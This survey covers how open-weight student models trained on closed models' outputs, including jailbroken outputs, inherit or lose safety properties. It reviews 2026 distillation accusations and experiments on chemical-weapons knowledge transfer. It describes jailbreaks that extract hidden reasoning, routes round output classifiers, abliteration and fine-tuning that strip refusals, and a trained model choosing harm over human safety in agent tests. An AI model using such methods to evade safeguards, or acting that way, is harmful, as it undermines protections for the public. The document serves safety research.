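# Safety properties of open-weight models trained on jailbroken outputs of closed models

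## Distillation, jailbreaks and open weights

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

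Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually a way to get a small, cheap model to do much of what a large one does. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a jailbroken output is a harmful answer obtained this way. Anyone who collects such answers from a closed model can train an open-weight student on them. The result is a derived model, a term that covers both models trained on another model's outputs and models built directly from another model's weights.

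### Training on a teacher's text

The student usually starts out as a working language model. Its training data are pairs, each made of a request *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, which is a string of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*_T. At each position the student receives the request and the teacher's tokens so far, and assigns a probability to the token that the teacher actually produced next. The training loss adds up how badly it did:

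$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ is the student's weights and *y*_{<t} is the teacher's tokens before position *t*. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the amount a token adds grows without limit as its probability nears zero. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower this sum across thousands of answers.

Suppose the request is to name a gas lighter than air, and the teacher's answer begins "Helium is one". In this invented example, the student initially gives a probability of 0.2 to "Helium" as the opening token, 0.5 to "is" after that, and 0.1 to "one" after "Helium is". Using natural logarithms, the losses for the three tokens are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.6. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the total loss falls to about 1.4. The probabilities at each position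 add up to one, so raising the probability of "Helium" lowers the total probability of other openings. If the request had been harmful and the teacher's text a jailbroken output, training would have made "Sorry" a less likely opening. The loss formula has no term for whether an answer is safe, and only experiments can show whether a change on one set of requests will spread to others.

This loss is a special case of a more general one, and it applies when the trainer can see only the teacher's text. The textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trainer who can read the teacher's full set of probabilities, *q*, and trains the student's probabilities, *p*, to match them. The usual measure of mismatch at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*) over all possible tokens. If the teacher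 gave 0.7 to "Helium" and 0.25 to "Hydrogen", the student would learn that hydrogen was also a plausible answer. For an outsider who sees only the word "Helium", *q* is 1 on that token and 0 on all others, so the sum reduces to −log *p*, the loss above.

That difference in access is also the main technical difference between an outsider's distillation and a laboratory's distillation of its own model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that authorized distillation can use the teacher's probabilities and internal states, while outsiders often have only its outputs. A laboratory can also give the student the same safety training as the teacher and run it behind the same filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and accuses three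 Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission.

A student model can be trained on a teacher's text alone. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), students trained on 4,000 teacher responses without receiving the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), text carries the teacher's decisions together with its phrasing and tone, and the student learns both. A stronger teacher does not always make a better student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small models that gain more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains of thought.

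### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers protect closed models with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, usually as training to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and can include classifiers (separate models that check requests and answers and block some of them), account checks, and monitors that look for patterns of abuse. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training. A jailbreak against such a service may have to defeat more than one safeguard, since the output classifier can still block an answer after a prompt overcomes the model's refusals.

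Training a student on a teacher's text does not copy the classifier that guards the teacher. The classifier is a separate program with its own weights, and its judgments are not part of the student's loss. It affects the student only by determining which answers reach the collector. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) gathered harmless answers from a Claude system guarded by classifiers, discarded the refusals and trained on the remaining 4,035 answers. If they had kept the refusals, the student might have learned to respond to similar requests with similar refusals, but this would have been a new behavior of the model itself, with no separate program checking its outputs.

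The teacher's own refusals are a less clear-cut case, because a helpful answer can reflect some caution in what it omits or warns against. The student does not necessarily learn that caution. In *DART* (2026), a student acquired its teacher's reasoning but not the implicit constraints that had kept the teacher's outputs safe, and the paper offers only a hypothesis as to why. Anthropic goes further and calls illicitly distilled models "unlikely to retain" the original safeguards. It has a commercial interest in discouraging the practice, and its post reports no safety tests of any student. The way distillation works supports part of the claim, since it does not copy the teacher's filters. The student may still have other safeguards, either because it learned to refuse before distillation or because its developer added safety training afterwards.

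### Once the weights are public

Publishing the student's weights makes any safeguards it has less reliable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can trivially switch them off. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some businesses using these two open-weight models would have to rebuild the system-level protections that come with its hosted models.

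The only remaining safeguards are those in the weights, and fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. This is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which produced the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself. The framework adds that most users lack the expertise and computing power to fine-tune the very largest models. But one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

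Tse and colleagues prefer an earlier protection, which is to filter hazardous material out of a model's pretraining data. A user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned but could try to teach it, and jailbroken outputs are one conceivable source of the missing material.

Nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which is a significant barrier for casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, but private copies remain.

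Anyone who holds the weights can also edit them to suppress refusals, without using a teacher model. Hobbyists publish many such models under the label "abliterated". This editing does not by itself teach the model any chemistry or programming, whereas distillation can add knowledge as well as change behavior, and requires only the teacher's text. People combine the two methods, which makes it hard to trace a derived model's behavior to its source. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for instance, trained abliterated students on Claude's answers. If a model made this way answers every harmful request, the editing alone may be the reason.

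### Four kinds of training data

"Trained on a closed model's outputs" can describe very different collections of text.

Most distillation uses ordinary helpful answers, such as worked mathematics, code and explanations, which can be obtained without a jailbreak. Training on these answers can still affect safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), student models from several families already refused harmful requests, but distillation on harmless tasks made them more likely to comply.

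A trainer may also collect refusals, usually to make the student safer. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student learned the safety behavior without the excessive refusals. *SafeSteer* uses on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student has produced, so the result does not show what would happen if someone trained a student on a file of refusals.

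Harmless answers from a field close to a dangerous one look like ordinary answers when read individually. The choice of questions sets them apart. Kaunismaa and colleagues used everyday organic chemistry as the harmless field close to chemical weapons. An output filter that checks each answer separately has little to block in such material, and blocking the whole field would shut out legitimate chemists and students.

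A jailbroken output contains dangerous content and shows a model complying with a harmful request, so a student model trained on it could in principle learn both the content and the compliance, though it may learn neither very well. A harmful answer can be a bad answer, and Kaunismaa and colleagues stress that one wrong temperature or solvent can make a chemical procedure useless. They also trained students on harmful chemical-weapons answers from the same teacher that had supplied the harmless ones, which allowed a rare side-by-side comparison. Few studies use deliberately collected jailbroken outputs, and most of the evidence on distillation and safety concerns the other kinds of data.

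### Four things that might pass to the student

Dangerous knowledge is the ability to give a correct and usable answer to a harmful request. One measure of how much a student has gained is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here *m* is a score on a test, *W* is the student before training, *F* is the student after training, and *S* is a strong reference model. If the student's score rises from 2 to 4 and the reference model scores 6, training has recovered half the gap.

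Testers usually report willingness to comply as a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the student answers. The rate does not measure the quality of those answers.

A student model's wider character is how it behaves in situations its training data didn't cover, such as whether it deceives users or accepts harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly across many areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

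Finally, a student model may pick up a teacher model's trait from text that shows no sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up unsafe habits even from filtered data. If so, reading through a training set is not enough to show that it is safe.

These are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same student. The students in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study had already lost their refusals before training started, so any improvement in their harmful answers had to come from greater ability rather than greater willingness. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to tolerate harm, then tested it on scenarios in which an agent must choose between its business objective and human safety. It avoided the harmful option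 in 25% of them, against 51% for the original model. Testing only on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, would have missed this change, because the altered model complied with 5.5% of the requests and the original with 4.5%, a statistically insignificant difference. Students trained only on the altered model's correct answers to science and general reasoning questions, with no jailbroken outputs, generally also avoided the harmful option less often, though the effect was much weaker when the experiment started from a different teacher. Their compliance with harmful requests followed no consistent pattern.

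The four do not matter equally for an open-weight student. Anyone with modest skill may be able to remove its refusals, so a low compliance rate at release is weak reassurance. Dangerous knowledge is harder to add. A student that has gained such knowledge but still refuses to share it may therefore be a greater risk than one that answers everything but knows little, because one short round of fine-tuning may be enough to remove the refusals.

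## Reports of who collects closed models' outputs, and what they collect

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three US security agencies each accused outsiders, most of them Chinese AI companies, of collecting closed models' outputs in bulk. The accusers say the collectors wanted coding, reasoning and agent skills (the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools). None of them says that a company set out to collect jailbroken outputs. The closest allegation is Anthropic's claim that Zhipu collected hacking skills from American models before it released its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI outside China, helped write one of the risk frameworks described above.

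### Coding and reasoning by the million

On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

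DeepSeek used Claude partly to score answers against a rubric. The scores could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that score well. A student model trained this way learns Claude's standard for a good answer without copying its text. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. These alternatives were the only material in the February disclosure about what a model should decline to discuss, and they would make a student model more evasive.

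Other accusations from that month are less detailed. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions one campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. According to Just Security, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs.

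In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, gives Anthropic's figure at that stage as 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges and described campaigns by six other companies.

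| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it collected, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning on agent tasks and software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Claude's answers to Moonshot's own customers, and Claude's reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Claude's answers to DeepSeek's own customers, and Claude's reasoning |
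| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, and grades for other models' answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | New answers to its users' past conversations and coding sessions |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | Conversations bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | Probably conversations from a proxy service it runs through a shell company |

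These totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks. Also, not every exchange is a training example. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning Zhipu had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

The campaign OpenAI disclosed on September 30 was much smaller. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fit the pattern. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it says it shut the operation down. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but could not say whether all of it was related.

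These users wanted the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI and Anthropic now hide from customers or show only in summary. Reasoning is valuable as training data because it contains the steps that a final answer leaves out. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports results from Anthropic's own tests. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarized reasoning.

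### Jailbreaks that yield reasoning

Several of the accusations mention jailbreaks. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS International that the campaigns used "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI accused the company of jailbreaking OpenAI's service to take reasoning traces.

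"Jailbreaking" is a fair word for what the collectors did, because they tricked the models into revealing hidden reasoning that the models should refuse to reveal. But the output they collected is usually a worked solution to an ordinary coding or mathematics problem. Training a student model on such solutions gives it no examples of a model agreeing to help with something harmful. A headline that mentions "jailbreaking" in connection with distillation is therefore poor evidence that anyone gathered harmful answers.

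Hidden reasoning could still contain unsafe material by accident. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that such reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. For example, a model might work through part of a dangerous procedure before refusing. OpenAI does not report that this happened.

Anthropic makes a broader claim in its September report, based on its own research: distilling a frontier model into a student can help produce dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. If this is right, a company could acquire a dangerous model by collecting only good programming answers, and the absence of unsafe answers from these disclosures would be less reassuring than it seems. The report gives no numbers or test design for the finding, so the claim still needs to be checked against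 published experiments.

### What Anthropic alleges about GLM-5.3

The Zhipu case goes beyond general skills to hacking. According to Anthropic's September report, before GLM-5.3 came out, the company's researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to create capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Zhipu first tried to get solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. It then distilled the top model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

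On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) shortened this account to a statement that Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. In the fuller account, GLM-5.3 learned to hack mostly from a competitor's model, but someone who read only the October post could easily conclude that it had learned from Claude.

Anthropic presumably received the other model's answers on its servers, because Opus 4.6 could grade a solution only if Zhipu sent it one. The rest of the account is harder to assess. Anthropic says that Zhipu employees switched models because they judged the safeguards elsewhere to be weaker, but it does not explain how it learned their reasons. It published no sample solutions or logs, and no count of the exchanges in this part of the campaign. It also gives no evidence that it observed the training, so the inference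 that GLM-5.3 learned from the collected solutions rests on timing and apparent purpose. That inference is reasonable, since there are few other reasons to collect and grade such answers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the solutions were jailbroken outputs. The other company may have allowed its model to help with capture-the-flag challenges, since security students routinely solve them by attacking practice targets. Anthropic does not say that Zhipu used jailbreaks on that model, and weaker safeguards would have made them less necessary. Yet real attacks require much the same skill. The case may thus resemble Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment with harmless chemistry answers more than training on harmful answers obtained through jailbreaks. The model may have given each solution without a jailbreak, even though the solutions together taught something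 dangerous.

OpenAI has since published a result that makes this kind of transfer more plausible. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 20, presents distillation as a safety problem and singles out exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the experiment in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI trained copies of one base model on either a teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. This comparison does not show how much either group improved over the base model, and the student was OpenAI's rather than Zhipu's.

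### Resold conversations and small collections

A developer that buys recorded conversations gets answers to whatever the original users asked. Anthropic describes a market of proxy services that use networks of false accounts to resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operators often save the conversations without the users' knowledge and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on transcripts from this market.

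Some users of these services make worrying requests. One reseller in Anthropic's September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one of those customers had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude helped, and the classifiers did not block it, because the work was dual-use (helpful for medicine as well as for weapons) and focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic does not say that anyone sold this conversation or trained on it. But a developer who buys conversations in bulk could get similar material in a student model's training data without asking for it.

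The same could happen through the relaying listed in the table. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges for training. One request was for an analysis of camera footage to find out whether a tracked individual was behaving abnormally. Another came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. Anthropic does not report how Claude responded to these requests or whether the responses reached a training set.

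Smaller collections are easier to document because the collectors often describe them openly. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A later project with the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems. All three papers describe collecting ordinary helpful answers. The collectors had no obvious reason to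 exaggerate, so their papers are some of the best evidence that the practice is common.

Hobbyists have come closer to collecting outputs for unsafe behavior. Since 2023, some have taken public sets of ChatGPT answers, deleted the refusals and moral warnings, trained open-weight students on the rest, and published the results as "uncensored" models. These sets still consist mostly of ordinary answers, since deleting a refusal does not add a harmful answer. Many of the students started as base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so the filtering kept them from learning refusals rather than removing ones they had learned. These models are evidence of demand for compliant models, but they provide little evidence about what a student learns from jailbroken outputs.

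A few thousand harmful answers could go unnoticed in the large campaigns. A set of harmful answers as large as Kaunismaa and colleagues' harmless set would make up about one in every 4,000 of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. A campaign summarized as targeting coding and tool use could also have collected a few thousand answers on something else, and only the full logs or the training data could rule that out. So far, though, there is no evidence that any of the accused companies collected such a set.

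### Checking the accusations

Anthropic explained its February attributions in some detail. It cited IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronized traffic, and said that account metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that the timing of MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans, and that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Anthropic, other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Investigators use this sort of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave less detail, citing no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and telling CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". SCSP, although alarmed by the campaigns, describes Anthropic's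 counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and both want changes in US policy. Anthropic used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and OpenAI's November post called on Congress to legislate and tighten export controls, as 新智元 reports. However, Anthropic says that turning away distillers has cost it meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens of paid traffic. 许 reports this as a real commercial sacrifice, although the figure again comes from Anthropic. The two companies' accounts partly support each other, since both accuse Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning over the summer of 2026 and describe much the same method. But the companies share threat information, so these may not be independent findings.

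The broadest account is a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, issued on September 8 by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The skills they list for DeepSeek include legal work, question answering and creative writing. For Moonshot, they list software engineering, mathematics and general training data. They do not accuse either company of seeking harmful answers.

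The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of these details cannot be right as written. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, which is also on the list. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published later, but the mid-2025 end date would still be wrong.

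The advisory's section on Moonshot lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the sources of "restricted proprietary functionalities", even though it is an open-weight model. The section also says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, a failed attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. The companies' disclosures also support the advisory's general charge, but these problems make it a weak source for which teacher trained which student, information needed to explain a particular model's unsafe behavior.

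### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. The ministry said the accusations lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The US Commerce Department had raised the subject in July at talks in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials there called distillation standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

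They are right that distillation is a standard technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that it is "not inherently nefarious", and that outside researchers commonly distill models from the major companies. But the American complaint is mostly about false accounts, stolen payment details and evasion of access rules, which a general defense of distillation does not address. The Chinese companies have said little to help settle the facts. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters, and Johnson's article includes no reply from Moonshot.

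Sources also disagree about how much the collecting matters. The advisory calls distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, pointing to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP shows the gap on one combined index shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. Such trends cannot settle the dispute because, as SCSP cautions, the scores do not separate distilled ability from home-grown progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further.

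This uncertainty also limits what anyone can infer about safety. If most of a Chinese model's ability comes from its developer's own work, its dangerous knowledge may come from that work too, and the developer could have built an identical model without any answers from Claude or GPT.

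## Experiments on whether dangerous knowledge passes to the student

Researchers can isolate a teacher's contribution in a controlled experiment by training several copies of one student on different data and comparing them. Only one published study, by Kaunismaa and colleagues, appears to have compared jailbroken outputs with harmless answers this way. It tested students on eight tasks about chemical weapons. The student learned more from harmful answers than from the same teacher's harmless ones, but it learned most from a newer teacher's harmless answers.

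### One student, several training sets

The student in the main experiments was an abliterated version of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, which had already lost its refusals. The teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the direct comparison, the researchers built harmful and harmless training sets by the same procedure so that they would differ mainly in subject. The harmless answers were about making ordinary organic compounds, and the harmful answers were jailbroken outputs about chemical weapons. The researchers removed harmful examples that mentioned any agent in the test, so the student had to apply what it had read about other weapons.

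The researchers report performance gap recovered, the share of the score gap between the untrained student and a reference model that training closes. The reference was a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the student scores 1 before training and the reference scores 3, a trained score of 1.8 means 40% recovered, 3.4 means 120%, and 0.9 means −5%. A half-point gain counts as 50% where the reference leads by one point, but only 12.5% where it leads by four. Very small gaps would produce extreme percentages, so they kept only tasks on which the reference led by more than four standard errors.

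These are the averages across tasks for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken outputs about other chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless chemistry, matched to the harmful set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Harmless chemistry, larger separate set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless chemistry, larger separate set | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
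| Chemistry textbooks as plain text | none | −4.6% |
| Chemistry textbooks as questions and answers | none | −1.7% |

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the teacher, training on its jailbroken outputs produced a gain about 50% larger than training on the matched harmless answers. A safeguard that blocked all harmful answers would therefore have reduced the gain by about a third.

The 50.9% may be too low, because someone who collected harmful answers to use them would have no reason to leave out the weapons of interest. Jailbroken outputs might also be worse than what the teacher could produce without safeguards. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, where Claude scored slightly higher with the jailbreak (2.85) than without it (2.75). They could not repeat the check on harmful tasks because they had no version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards.

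### A newer teacher

Switching to Claude 4 Opus, a model less than a year newer, made a larger difference than switching to harmful answers. Claude 4 Opus's answers recovered 71.1%, about 32 points more than the 38.8% recovered by the older teacher's answers to the same questions. Harmful content added about 17 points. The 71.1% is not directly comparable to the 33.7% for harmless data because those two students trained on different sets of questions.

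The 71.1% is still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it does not show that the student came close to Claude 4 Opus. On one task the student recovered about 180%. If all eight tasks counted equally, the other seven averaged about 56%. The researchers saw the same upward trend with successive OpenAI models as teachers. They did not report training a student on harmful answers from Claude 4 Opus, so it is unknown whether harmful content would still add 17 points with a stronger teacher.

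The presence of jailbroken outputs in an open-weight model's training data is therefore a poor guide to the model's dangerous knowledge. The teacher's ability and the subject of the questions may matter more. Filters on harmful answers still have some effect, but someone collecting training data could more than offset it by waiting for the next teacher model and asking it harmless questions.

The researchers used textbooks to check whether any chemistry text would work as well. The textbooks did not, but they covered only high school to undergraduate level and are a weak stand-in for everything that is public. The researchers also trained four open-weight models on their own answers to chemistry questions. These students gained little or got worse, so the training procedure alone does not explain the improvement. Students trained on Claude's harmless answers recovered between 24.7% of the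 gap, for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, and 38.8%, for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Grading the answers

Nobody tried any of the procedures in a laboratory. The scores measure how good an answer looks to a grader, and another model did most of the grading.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also used an earlier method, which counts how many expected technical terms an answer contains. It gave a higher figure for Llama 3.3 70B, with 61.5% of the gap recovered on the larger harmless set. But a keyword count misses steps in an impossible order and gives credit for a correct term even when it appears beside a mistake that would ruin the procedure. The researchers therefore had a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each answer with several reference answers, one part of the procedure at a time. The scale runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. All the percentages in the table come from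 this second method.

To check the model judge, chemical-weapons experts read 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks and chose the better answer in each pair. The model judge chose the same answer 88% of the time, and the keyword count did so 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time, so the keyword count was hardly better than measuring length. Length could also have misled the model judge, which tends to rate longer answers as more detailed, so the researchers kept answers to similar lengths.

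In a second check, a model planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The judge lowered the score in 50.9% of cases, while the keyword count did so in 10.5%. The harmful-data result is also 50.9%, by coincidence. The third check used published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless compounds. The judge gave them 4.6 on average, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for Llama. The published procedures scored no higher than Llama on the keyword count, and far lower than Claude.

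The judge is clearly the better measure, but it missed about half of the planted mistakes, and in this field one mistake can spoil the result. Its scores can show that one set of answers is better on average than another, but not that a student's procedure would work. A student that has recovered half the gap in these scores is therefore not necessarily half as useful to someone with a laboratory. The direct comparison also rests on one student, one teacher and at most eight tasks, one of which is mainly about a biological agent.

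### Style and substance

A student might score well because it has learned to sound like its teacher. This worry dates from 2023, when developers trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained such students, with up to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ordinary ChatGPT output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Training made the students fluent and confident, and raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to about 98%. But it did not improve their performance on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving.

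One test consisted of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 20 before training, and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations lowered the student's score to 15 (−45% of the performance gap recovered). Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised it to 27 (64% recovered). Format may explain part of this difference, since the test required an exact match and conversational training encourages long answers.

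Gudibande and colleagues found that students improve where the training data cover the subject, which fits the chemistry results well. They also concluded more broadly that imitation was a "false promise" and that developers would do better to build stronger base models, but later results in cybersecurity show that this does not hold as a general rule.

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers in several fields. Training on organic chemistry answers recovered 33.7% of the gap when the answers included synthesis and 28.6% when they didn't. Inorganic chemistry answers had much the same length and layout, but training on them recovered only 11.2%, and training on answers about making inorganic compounds recovered 7.4%. If the gains came mostly from style, all of these fields should have helped about equally. Biology answers recovered 16.9%, but much of that came from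 the one biological task.

These results also bear on Anthropic's claim that distillation can help produce dangerous abilities that the collected exchanges barely cover. Training on harmless answers from a neighboring field clearly can improve a student's harmful answers. But the effect shrinks quickly as the fields become less related, and the study did not test whether training on ordinary programming answers makes a student better at making weapons.

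### Teaching new knowledge or drawing out old

A student may answer better after training because it learned new facts, or because a few examples were enough to get it to use facts it already had from pretraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) distinguishes eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a capability, whereas teaching one takes more information.

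Scores before and after training cannot separate the two. A student that cannot do a task and a student that merely does not do it may both start at zero and finish at the same level. Donoway and colleagues instead add up how surprised the student is along the way:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

EDL stands for excess description length. The first term in the brackets is the student's loss on training example *i* just before it trains on that example. The second is the student's average loss on new examples after training. Their difference shows how much the student still had to improve at that point, and the sum estimates how much reusable information it learned from the data.

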